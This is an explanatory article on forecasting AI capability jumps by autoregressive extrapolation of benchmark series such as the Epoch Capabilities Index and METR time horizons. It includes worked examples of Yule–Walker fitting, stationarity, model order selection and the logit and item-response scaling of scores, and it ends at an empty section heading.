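# Can autoregressive extrapolation of AI benchmark trends forecast capability jumps?

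## Benchmark series, linear prediction and what counts as a jump

An autoregressive (AR) model forecasts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of earlier values. Economists, climate scientists and signal engineers use such models widely, partly because they need only the series itself. Scores on standard tests of artificial intelligence (AI) form series of this kind, as do the amounts of computation that developers spend on building AI systems. Both have risen for years, and forecasters naturally extrapolate the trends. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls such an extrapolation of its own capability scores a "naive forecast". However, people most want warning of capability jumps, which are rises in measured capability far larger than the trend and its usual errors allow.

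### What the series measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run an AI model on the tasks and usually report the percentage it gets right. (In this field, "model" can mean either the AI system being tested or the equation that forecasts its successors' scores.) The percentage can't distinguish a bad model from a far worse one if both score 0%, and it may not distinguish a good model from an excellent one because both may score 100%. It is useful only between those limits, and AI models pass through that range quickly. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the leading models bunch near the top, so the record is too short for most statistical methods to work well.

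Epoch AI's remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for model capability that its researchers estimate from many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's overview of the method). Models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (August 2025), at its medium setting, got 78% on a mock version of an American high-school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. Epoch AI estimates the model's ECI at about 142 from these and other results.

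The scale's units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scale also has no maximum, unlike a single benchmark, which stops being useful once models get close to its top score.

Another widely used measure, the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is based on how long tasks take people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human duration. The time horizon is the duration at which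 the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and the AI usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

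METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since fallen to about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Forecasters work with the logarithm of the horizon because steady doubling then makes a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and so equal steps on the log scale. The time horizon and the ECI do move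 together to some degree. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

The original time-horizon tasks all had clear criteria that a computer could check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest capability measurements. The update added far longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A time-horizon forecast mainly predicts performance on checkable technical work, and a jump in the time horizon may not extend to other kinds of work.

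Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model, that is, while adjusting the model's internal numbers so that its outputs improve. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is an input to AI development, whereas benchmarks measure the results. A developer can know this figure before anyone has tested the model, which makes it attractive as an early indicator, but the same amount of compute yields more capability over time. Epoch AI estimates that, because of better software, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

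### From dated results to a time series

Each benchmark result includes a model's name, release date and score. Releases are irregular, but an AR model needs values at equal intervals. The forecaster therefore picks a period, such as a quarter, and builds a frontier series by recording the best score any released model had reached by the end of each period. If the best new models in four successive quarters score 150, 154, 152 and 159, the frontier series is 150, 154, 154, 159, because the third quarter's 152 is below the earlier best of 154.

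Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave an ECI score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which appeared on November 9, 2026, and 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had put Astra at 166. Such revisions are normal, since Epoch AI fits the index to all its data jointly and new results can shift the scores of old models. But a forecaster who takes Astra's score from Lee and Fable's from the later brief will record a rise of 8 points, when the rise within a single edition of the index is 5.

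### The autoregressive model and stationarity

Write x_t for the value of the series in period t. An AR model of order p is then

x_t = c + a_1 x_(t-1) + ... + a_p x_(t-p) + e_t

This quarter's value equals a constant c, plus a weighted sum of the previous p quarters' values, plus an error e_t, which is the part that can't be predicted from past values. The forecaster estimates the constant and the weights from the record, commonly with the Yule–Walker equations, sets the unknown future error to its expected value of zero, and computes the next value. To forecast two quarters ahead, the forecaster uses the first forecast in place of the missing observation and repeats the calculation.

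For example, an autoregressive model could forecast how far a city's daily temperature will be above or below the norm for the date, with a constant of 0 and a weight of 0.7 on the previous day's difference. If today is 5 degrees warmer than the norm, the forecast is 3.5 degrees above the norm for tomorrow, 2.45 for the day after, and so on towards the norm.

A series like this is stationary, to a good approximation, over a few decades. Its mean and variance stay constant, and the covariance between two values (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) depends only on the time between them. For example, consecutive days are related in the same way this year as they were ten years ago. A forecaster can therefore estimate one set of weights from the past and apply it to the future. Statisticians also use a stricter definition, which covers the whole probability distribution, but linear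 prediction needs only the weak one.

A frontier series that only rises is not stationary. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 in August 2025, and fifteen months later Fable 5.2 had an ECI of 174. The frontier's average over that period describes neither endpoint and probably won't describe any future quarter. The slope has also changed. Bogaart and colleagues note that scores have climbed faster since late 2024, when AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

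### What it means to forecast a jump

Forecasting a jump can mean different things. The most ambitious goal is to predict its date, for example by saying in June that the frontier will leave its trend in the fourth quarter. A forecaster could also predict the size of a jump without its date, and say that the next break will be worth about a year of ordinary progress. A more modest goal is to forecast accurately once the jump has happened, so that after one surprising quarter the next forecasts start from the right level and rise at the right pace.

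To predict the date of a jump, a forecaster needs some sign that reliably precedes jumps. To estimate its size, the forecaster needs a record of earlier jumps or a theory of what causes them. To recover afterwards, the forecaster needs only a method that adjusts quickly to new data and a correct interpretation of the surprise. Interpreting it correctly is harder than it may seem, because the same surprising value can be the start of several different histories. The invented index below gains 2 points a quarter until a surprise in the third quarter.

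| What happens | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 |
| One-off level shift | 100 | 102 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 102 | 107 | 112 | 117 |
| Outlier that reverses | 100 | 102 | 110 | 106 | 108 |

After the level shift, the series runs parallel to its old trend but 6 points higher, so a forecaster who adds 6 points to the old trend will be right. After the change of slope, the series gains 5 points a quarter instead of 2. Its distance from the old trend grows from 3 points to 6 and then 9, so the first reading badly understates the change. The outlier departs from the trend for only one quarter. In the third quarter, the level shift and the outlier are both at 110, and no calculation using the series up to that date can distinguish them.

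Outliers often come from measurement. Developers can tune an AI model to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may then overestimate the model's capability. Estimates of long time horizons are also noisy because few very long tasks are available. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with either a very large jump or almost none.

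Outliers are even harder to spot in a frontier series, because a running maximum never falls. The last row of the table would become 100, 102, 110, 110, 110, which would look like a level shift followed by a stall. The false record remains until a later model exceeds it or someone re-estimates the score.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Index points and horizon doublings can't be compared directly, so it helps to convert both into time. The size of a jump in years is how far the new value is above the trend, divided by the trend's yearly rate. In the invented index, the trend rises by 8 points a year and reaches 104 in the third quarter. A reading of 110 that quarter is 6 points above the trend, which puts it 6/8 = 0.75 years, or nine months, ahead.

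The measure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes a search through the history of technology for abrupt advances. In its example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and has now reached 800. The trend would have brought it to 610, so the remaining 190 units amount to 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

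The result depends heavily on the rate used as the divisor. Suppose the forecaster of the invented index had judged the earlier pace to be 16 points a year. The expected value for the third quarter would then be 106, and the same reading of 110 would count as a jump of 4/16 of a year, or three months. AI Impacts left the choice of trend to its researchers' judgment, but they kept the old rate after a single surprise and started a new, faster trend only after two in a row. They also called a jump "robust" only if it clearly departed from an established trend, because it is unsurprising for a new point to miss a line through sparse or scattered data.

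AI Impacts called a jump substantial if it equaled ten years of progress and large if it equaled a hundred, but these thresholds are too high to be useful for AI. The ECI rose by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, so a ten-year jump would have to add about 190 points at once. The interesting jumps in AI equal only months of progress, which makes them easy to confuse with noise. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend set by earlier reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues described it as "just one data point".

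The equations that supply an AR model's weights assume that the dependence between values a given number of periods apart stays fixed, but a lasting jump changes it. It is an open question whether extrapolation can still predict the date or size of a jump, or can only give sound forecasts after the jump has happened.

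## Fitting the predictor with the Yule–Walker equations

The first autoregressive model described sunspots. Their number rises and falls over roughly eleven years, and astronomers had long treated the record as a regular wave blurred by random errors. Yule (1927), in *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, instead compared the Sun to a pendulum that boys are pelting with peas. Each pea changes all of the pendulum's later motion, so the swings stay smooth but vary irregularly in height and timing, whereas a measurement error affects only one reading. Yule therefore predicted each year's sunspot number from the numbers of the two previous years and treated the difference between the actual and predicted numbers as that year's random disturbance.

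In 1931, Gilbert Walker, a mathematician who had run India's weather service for two decades, extended the method to any number of past values. *Sir Gilbert Walker and a Connection between El Niño and Statistics* (Katz, 2002) traces this work to his search for early signs of a failed monsoon. Walker wanted to model the air pressure at Darwin, in northern Australia, and thought its autocorrelations were too complicated for two weights. He matched a curve to them by trial and error, but the statistician Herman Wold later pointed out that no AR model could produce that curve. Statisticians now calculate the weights directly using the Yule–Walker equations, which link the weights to the autocorrelations.

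### Deriving the equations

Suppose that a series is weakly stationary, and subtract its mean, so that x_t is the deviation from the mean and the constant drops out. A linear forecast of x_t from the previous p values is

a_1 x_(t-1) + a_2 x_(t-2) + ... + a_p x_(t-p)

and its mean squared error is

M = E[(x_t - a_1 x_(t-1) - ... - a_p x_(t-p))²]

where E stands for the expected value, an average over everything that could have happened. The forecaster wants the weights that make M as small as possible. M is a quadratic function of the weights, shaped like a bowl, so at the bottom its slope is zero in every direction. Differentiating with respect to a_k and setting the result to zero gives

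-2 E[(x_t - a_1 x_(t-1) - ... - a_p x_(t-p)) x_(t-k)] = 0

for each k from 1 to p. The expression in the inner brackets is the forecast error. The best weights therefore leave an error that is uncorrelated with every past value in the forecast. This makes sense, because if the error still tended to be positive after a high x_(t-1), the forecaster could improve the forecast by raising a_1. The error that remains is the innovation, the part of the new value that the linear predictor could not obtain from past values.

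Multiplying out the brackets turns the rule into a set of equations. The expected value of x_t x_(t-k) is the autocovariance at lag k, γ_k, where a lag is the number of periods between two values. Dividing every autocovariance by the variance γ_0 gives the autocorrelations r_k, and the equations become

r_k = a_1 r_(k-1) + a_2 r_(k-2) + ... + a_p r_(k-p)

for k from 1 to p. Here r_0 is 1, and r_(-h) equals r_h, because the distance between two values is the same in both directions. These are the Yule–Walker equations. In matrix form they are R a = r, and for three weights they look like this:

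```
[ 1    r_1  r_2 ] [ a_1 ]   [ r_1 ]
[ r_1  1    r_1 ] [ a_2 ] = [ r_2 ]
[ r_2  r_1  1   ] [ a_3 ]   [ r_3 ]
```

The minimum mean squared error is γ_0 (1 - a_1 r_1 - ... - a_p r_p). NYU Stern's *The Yule Walker Equations* proves that the solution gives the best linear predictor of any weakly stationary series from its last p values, even if an AR model did not generate the series.

### One weight and two weights

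With p = 1, the single equation gives a_1 = r_1, so the weight of 0.7 in the earlier temperature example is the correlation between one day's deviation and the next day's.

With p = 2 the equations are r_1 = a_1 + a_2 r_1 and r_2 = a_1 r_1 + a_2, and solving them gives

a_1 = r_1 (1 - r_2) / (1 - r_1²)

a_2 = (r_2 - r_1²) / (1 - r_1²)

For the sunspot numbers of 1749 to 1924, Yule found r_1 = 0.81118 and r_2 = 0.43400. The denominator is 1 - 0.65801 = 0.34199. The first weight is therefore 0.81118 × 0.56600 / 0.34199 = 1.3425, and the second is (0.43400 - 0.65801) / 0.34199 = -0.6550. Adding the mean back produces a constant of 13.85, so the fitted model is

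x_t = 13.85 + 1.3425 x_(t-1) - 0.6550 x_(t-2) + e_t

If the count has risen from 80 to 100, the forecast for the next year is about 96, but if it has fallen from 120 to 100, the forecast is about 70. A model with one weight would give the same forecast in both cases because it uses only the last value. The second weight accounts for whether the count is rising or falling, and the two weights together leave only 19.5% of the variance unpredicted.

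Measurement error distorts these weights. Random errors increase the variance of the series but not the covariance between one value and the next, so they shrink every autocorrelation by the same proportion. If the true r_1 is 0.9 and measurement error makes up a fifth of the total variance, the observed r_1 will be 0.72. Yule suspected this effect when his fitted model implied a sunspot cycle of 10.6 years, shorter than the usual estimate. After smoothing the numbers to reduce such errors, he got 11.2 years. Benchmark scores contain measurement error too, and a forecaster who ignores it will tend to underestimate how much of one quarter's level carries over to the next.

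### Where stationarity comes in

The derivation relies on stationarity when it uses the same number, r_1, for every pair of neighbouring values in the matrix. Without stationarity, the correlation between the first and second quarters might differ from that between the second and third. The matrix would then contain a separate value for each pair of dates, and the best weights would change from one quarter to the next. Yule explicitly assumed that the correlation between last year and the year before was the same as the correlation between this year and last year.

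The expected values in the derivation are averages over all possible histories, but AI has had only one history. To estimate them, the forecaster has to average over time instead and hope that the averages converge to the expected values as the record grows. Statisticians call a series with this property ergodic. Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee it. If a fair coin toss fixed a series at +1 or -1 forever, the series would be stationary with an expected value of zero, but its average over time would always be +1 or -1. The averages of a steadily rising series don't converge at all, as with 100, 102, 104 and so on, whose mean rises by 1 with every new observation.

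The usual formula for the sample autocovariance also builds in stationarity. A record of n values contains n - h pairs that are h periods apart. The formula adds up the products of their deviations from the sample mean but divides the sum by n, not by n - h. With this divisor, the Yule–Walker equations always yield a stable model, in which the effect of a shock fades away, for any series that varies.

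The invented index from the first section shows the consequence. It rises in a straight line from 100 to 108 in five quarters, so the next value on the line is 110. The mean is 104, and the deviations from it are -4, -2, 0, 2 and 4. The products of neighbouring deviations sum to 8 + 0 + 0 + 8 = 16, and the squared deviations sum to 40. The estimated weight is 16/40 = 0.4, and the forecast is 104 + 0.4 × 4 = 105.6. This forecast is below the last value of 108, which is impossible because a frontier series can never fall.

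This happens because the Yule–Walker weights are the ones that best fit the record after a string of values equal to its mean is added at both ends. The padded record includes a drop from 108 back to 104 that never happened. The effect of this drop shrinks slowly as the record gets longer. For a perfectly straight line of n points, the estimated weight is 1 - 3/n, which is 0.79 for 14 quarters and 0.9 for 30, and remains below 1 at any length.

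Dividing by n - h avoids this shrinkage but gives up the guarantee of a stable model. The notes to the statsmodels function `yule_walker` warn that this divisor may produce an autocovariance matrix that is not positive definite, which means some combination of values would have a zero or negative variance. Missing observations can cause the same problem. SAS's *Autoregressive Error Model* describes a fix that shrinks the estimated autocorrelations until the matrix is usable again. Because the standard formula always gives a stable model, a stable fit is not evidence that the series itself is stationary.

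### The Levinson–Durbin recursion

A forecaster rarely knows in advance how many weights to use. The Levinson–Durbin recursion solves the equations for one weight, then two, then three, and reuses each solution to find the next. Let v be the share of the variance that the current model leaves unpredicted, starting with v_0 = 1. To go from m - 1 weights to m, calculate

k_m = (r_m - a_1 r_(m-1) - ... - a_(m-1) r_1) / v_(m-1)

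The numerator is the actual autocorrelation at lag m minus the one the current model implies. If the two are equal, the new weight k_m is zero and the old weights don't change. Otherwise k_m becomes the new last weight, each old weight a_j changes to a_j - k_m a_(m-j), and the unpredicted share falls to v_m = v_(m-1) (1 - k_m²).

For the sunspots, the recursion starts with k_1 = 0.8112 and v_1 = 0.3420. A model with only this weight implies an autocorrelation of 0.8112² = 0.6580 at lag 2, but the actual value is 0.4340. Dividing the difference, -0.2240, by v_1 gives k_2 = -0.6550. The first weight then changes from 0.8112 to 0.8112 + 0.6550 × 0.8112 = 1.3425, and v_2 is 0.195. These are the same results as before.

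The recursion works because stationarity makes the entries of R equal along each diagonal. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of weights, compared with the cube for ordinary elimination, as Bochman explains in *Yule-Walker Equations & Durbin-Levinson Recursion*. This difference hardly matters when fitting two or three weights to a quarterly AI series. The recursion also produces a useful sequence of k values. Each k_m is a partial autocorrelation, the correlation between values m periods apart after allowing for the values in between.

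The partial autocorrelations also explain why the fitted model is guaranteed to be stable. An AR model is stable exactly when every k_m lies between -1 and 1, and they all do when the matrix is positive definite.

### Choosing the number of weights

If a series follows an AR model of order p, all its partial autocorrelations beyond lag p are zero. Estimates from n observations are never exactly zero, so forecasters usually ignore those within ±1.96/√n. This band would contain about 95% of the estimates if the true value were zero. For 176 years of sunspot numbers, it is ±0.15. Yule's third, fourth and fifth partial autocorrelations had magnitudes of about 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05. Adding all three lags would have reduced the unpredicted share of the variance only from 19.5% to 19.3%, and Yule called adding them "an entire waste of time".

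The cut-off isn't always so clear. In *Linear Stochastic Processes*, Mandic fits models to about 300 years of sunspot data and also chooses two weights. But the last weights in his fits of orders three to six range from 0.13 to 0.26, all outside the ±0.11 band for 300 values, so applying the band strictly would mean adding more terms.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets the accuracy of the fit against the number of quantities that the forecaster has had to estimate. One common form is

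AIC = n log(s²) + 2k

where s² is the mean squared error on the data used for fitting, and k counts the weights, the constant and the error variance. The forecaster chooses the order with the lowest AIC. The penalty is necessary because s² normally falls when a model gains a weight, even if the weight captures nothing but noise. The plain AIC is too lenient when n is small, so the corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n - k - 1).

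The correction makes a large difference for a short series. With 14 quarterly values, going from one weight to two raises the plain penalty from 6 to 8 and the corrected one from 8.4 to 12.4. Adding the second weight therefore lowers the plain AIC if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about 13%, but lowers AICc only if the cut exceeds about 25%. A 25% cut corresponds to a partial autocorrelation of about 0.5, close to the ±0.52 band for 14 values, so AICc and the band broadly agree. Both will miss a moderate second-lag effect in a series this short.

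Using too few weights can also increase the error. Mandic generated an artificial series from an AR(2) model with an error variance of 1 and fitted models of different orders. The mean squared error was 5.26 with one weight, 1.04 with two and 1.06 with twenty. The eighteen extra weights raised the error only slightly, but his series had at least 400 values to estimate them from. A forecaster with 14 quarters of data has too few values to estimate that many weights, and will normally use only one or two.

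### Least squares and Burg's method

An AR model does not have to be stationary, and it can be fitted without the Yule–Walker equations. The simplest alternative is ordinary least squares. The forecaster lists each value next to the p values before it and chooses the constant and weights that minimise the squared errors on those rows. This method uses no imaginary padding and does not force the weights to be stable.

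MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Domain Methods* derives the Yule–Walker equations from least squares by replacing sums of lagged products with estimated autocovariances. This replacement ignores slight differences in which parts of the record the sums cover. In a long stationary series the effect is negligible, and Katz notes that for decades statisticians called both results least-squares estimates. In a short or trending series, the ends of the record matter a great deal.

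Burg's method follows the Levinson–Durbin steps but estimates each partial autocorrelation directly from the data. At every step it minimises the errors of forecasting forwards, from earlier values to later ones, together with those of forecasting backwards. It uses no padding either. However, it applies the same weights in both directions, which is justified only if the series is stationary, and it always produces a stable model. The three methods give quite different answers for the straight line from 100 to 108:

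| Method | Weight on the last value | Forecast of the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Yule–Walker | 0.40 | 105.6 |
| Burg | 0.67 | 106.7 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 110.0 |

Only least squares continues the line, with a weight of exactly 1 and a constant of 2. (The usual Burg calculation, like Yule–Walker, subtracts the mean first.)

The choice of fitting method matters much less for stationary series. The textbook chapter *Autoregressive Models* shows that Yule–Walker, least squares and maximum likelihood (which picks the weights that make the observed data most probable) are equally accurate in large samples. *Estimation methods of Matrix-valued AR model* (2025) reports similar average forecast errors for Yule–Walker, Burg and least squares on series where each observation is a table of numbers.

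The methods give different estimates when shocks take a long time to fade. On average, the sample autocovariance at lag h is roughly 1 - h/n times its true value, even before accounting for the effect of estimating the mean. Broersen (2009), in *Finite-Sample Bias Propagation in Autoregressive Estimation With the Yule–Walker Method*, shows that this small bias can make the fitted model badly misrepresent the weaker cycles in a series. *Computer Algebra Derivation of the Bias of Burg Estimators* (2016) reports that bias caused very large Yule–Walker errors in earlier simulations of AR(2) models close to the limit of stability. The paper also proves that, for models with one or two weights, Burg's method and least squares have the same bias to a first approximation. It recommends Burg's method because its estimates are always stable.

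That advice suits a series known to be stationary. A series at the limit of stationarity has a unit root, as when the weight on the last value is exactly 1 and shocks never fade. Ludwig (2013), in *Estimating Moving Average Processes with an improved version of Durbin's Method*, notes that least squares still converges to the right weights in this case, while Yule–Walker is biased. Least squares is therefore the natural choice when a series may not be stationary. However, it can also produce forecasts that grow without limit. If a series goes 100, 102, 106, 114, least squares finds a weight of 2 and forecasts 130, then 162.

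No method estimates the weights reliably from a very short record. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) calculates bias corrections for maximum likelihood, Burg and Yule–Walker estimates from series of 15 and 30 values. With 15 values, the correction moves estimates above 0.5 almost to 1. The corrected weights are less biased but vary more from sample to sample, and their overall error is slightly larger. An estimated weight of 0.6 from 15 quarters is therefore weak evidence about whether shocks fade within a year or hardly fade at all.

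### Forecasting several periods ahead

For an AR(1) model with mean μ and weight a, substituting the equation into itself h times gives

x_(t+h) - μ = a^h (x_t - μ) + e_(t+h) + a e_(t+h-1) + ... + a^(h-1) e_(t+1)

The future errors have an expected value of zero, so the forecast is μ + a^h (x_t - μ). If a lies between -1 and 1, a^h shrinks towards zero as h grows, so the forecast approaches the mean.

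The forecast error consists of the terms that the forecaster set to zero. They are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up. If each error has variance σ², the variance of the forecast error is

σ² (1 + a² + a⁴ + ... + a^(2(h-1))) = σ² (1 - a^(2h)) / (1 - a²)

As h grows, this approaches σ²/(1 - a²), which is the variance of the series itself. In the temperature example, with a weight of 0.7 and a day that is 5 degrees warmer than the norm, suppose that the daily error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and follows a normal distribution:

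| Days ahead | Forecast above the norm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | ±3.9 |
| 2 | 2.45 | ±4.8 |
| 5 | 0.84 | ±5.4 |
| 10 | 0.14 | ±5.5 |
| 100 | 0.00 | ±5.5 |

Ten days ahead, today's warmth adds almost nothing to the forecast, and the interval has almost stopped widening. The forecast is then close to the mean temperature, and the interval reflects the ordinary range of temperatures. These intervals assume that the weight, the mean and the error variance are exactly right, so they should be wider in practice, especially if the record is short.

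Models with more weights behave similarly, although their forecasts may swing around the mean as they approach it. In Yule's sunspot model, the forecast error one year ahead has a standard deviation of 15.4. The model's formula implies that this rises to about 26 two years ahead and 31 three years ahead, already close to the whole series' standard deviation of 34.7. After one full cycle, only about a tenth of the original swing remains in the forecast.

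This behaviour makes sense for temperatures and sunspots, which return to their usual levels. For AI capability, it would mean forecasting a return to the average of past models, with an interval as wide for next year as for the next decade. If a is exactly 1, the forecast stays at the last value and the error variance is hσ², which grows without limit as h increases.

### What Wold's theorem promises

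Forecasters sometimes justify AR models by citing a theorem that Wold published in 1938. The theorem divides any weakly stationary series into two parts. One part, such as a repeating wave, is perfectly predictable from its own past. The other is a weighted sum of the current innovation and all earlier ones, with fixed weights. Mandic adds that models combining past values with past errors can approximate this second part arbitrarily closely. In most practical cases, an AR model with enough weights can too.

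"Enough" weights may be far more than a short record can support, and the theorem offers no way to find them. It guarantees that the innovations are uncorrelated, but not that they are independent, so a nonlinear method might predict something that the best linear predictor misses. *Autoregressive Models* notes that the best linear forecast may therefore be less accurate than the best forecast of any kind. No linear forecast from past values can predict the innovations, including a capability jump if it arrives as one large innovation.

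Most importantly, the theorem covers only stationary series. The perfectly predictable part of such a series can include a wave that repeats forever, but not a line that keeps rising.

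## Building a series from benchmark scores

Yule's sunspot record already had one number for each year, but a forecaster of AI progress has to build the series first. Careless choices in building it can create a false jump or hide a real one.

### Ceilings and the logit

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. A straight line through the two scores rises by 6.6 percentage points a month, so it passes 100% within two weeks of the second score.

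Forecasters avoid such impossible values by transforming the score first. The logit of a score s, written as a fraction, is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(s) = log(s / (1 - s))

A score of 5% has a logit of -2.94, a score of 50% has a logit of 0, and a score of 97.6% has a logit of 3.71. The forecaster extends a straight line through the logits, which here rises by 0.475 a month. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), then converts the result back into a score, which always lies between 0 and 1.

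| Date | Straight line through the scores | Straight line through the logits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | -1.6% | 3.2% |
| July 2025 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| October 2026 | 104.2% | 98.5% |
| March 2027 | 137.3% | 99.9% |

However, the logit magnifies small differences near the ceiling, so one lucky answer from a leading model can look like a jump. On a test with 50 questions, going from 25 right answers to 26 raises the logit by 0.08. Going from 48 to 49 raises it by 0.71, and the fiftieth right answer makes it infinite.

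The real limits may also differ from 0% and 100%. Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If the ceiling is 95%, a model at 90% is much closer to it than the ordinary logit implies. The forecaster can replace s/(1 - s) in the logit with (s - floor)/(ceiling - s), but this requires knowing both limits, and the ceiling is usually uncertain until several models have stalled just below it.

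No transformation can recover information that the test did not collect. After a score of 97.6%, the largest possible gain is 2.4 points.

### Joining benchmarks with item response theory

The ECI gets around the ceiling by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses a form of item response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test questions from the same answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each AI model as a test-taker and each whole benchmark as a question. Their equation is

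score = σ(α (C - D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the older one and model B scores 88%, so B is 2 units more capable. B scores only 12% on the newer benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above B's capability. Model C has taken only the newer benchmark and scores 50%, which places it 4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

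In practice, researchers don't know the slopes either, so they need many models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and the researchers think their fit probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. Later results may therefore change the most recent capability estimates.

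The equation predicts the same scores if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double while the slopes halve. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI places the same two models at 130 and 150, so one of the original units equals about 24 ECI points.

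A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If Epoch AI added many coding benchmarks to the index, a model especially good at coding could gain points for that reason alone.

### Whether the steps are equal

An AR model fitted to the ECI treats a gain from 130 to 135 as equal to a gain from 155 to 160. Critics argue that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. Under the logistic function the researchers chose, with a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as 1 unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as 2. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

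The order of models' scores alone cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 rise steadily and scores of 1, 4, 9 and 16 accelerate, but both sets rank four models in the same way.

The critics also argue that changes in the tests could explain some of the ECI's acceleration, which Epoch AI estimates at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Benchmark designers write tests that separate the leading models of the day. Many benchmarks released since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models, and they tend to have steeper slopes than older ones. The time horizon may be distorted in the same way, because METR's task suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that may separate models more sharply.

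The best evidence that the ECI's spacing is not arbitrary is that the scale predicts data not used to build it. Ho and colleagues used no dates or compute figures in their fit, yet the capability of frontier models still rose along a roughly straight line over time. They also fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for a similar line based on a single science benchmark, GPQA Diamond. Such a close straight-line relationship would be surprising if the ECI's spacing were arbitrary.

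The relationship is less reassuring if both measures contain the same distortion, which is possible because both use logistic curves and both rely on harder reasoning tasks for recent models. The time horizon's steps are also uneven, since difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes in Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis. The reply is strong enough to justify forecasting the index, because anyone can compare the forecast with later scores, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI capability itself is rising steadily or accelerating.

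A forecaster can avoid the dispute by predicting when a new model will first beat a named predecessor, because that date is the same on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. The size of a jump, however, depends on the scale. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and Cotra reports an estimate of about 720 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier progress combined, but on a log scale it is 1.2 doublings.

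### Turning releases into quarters

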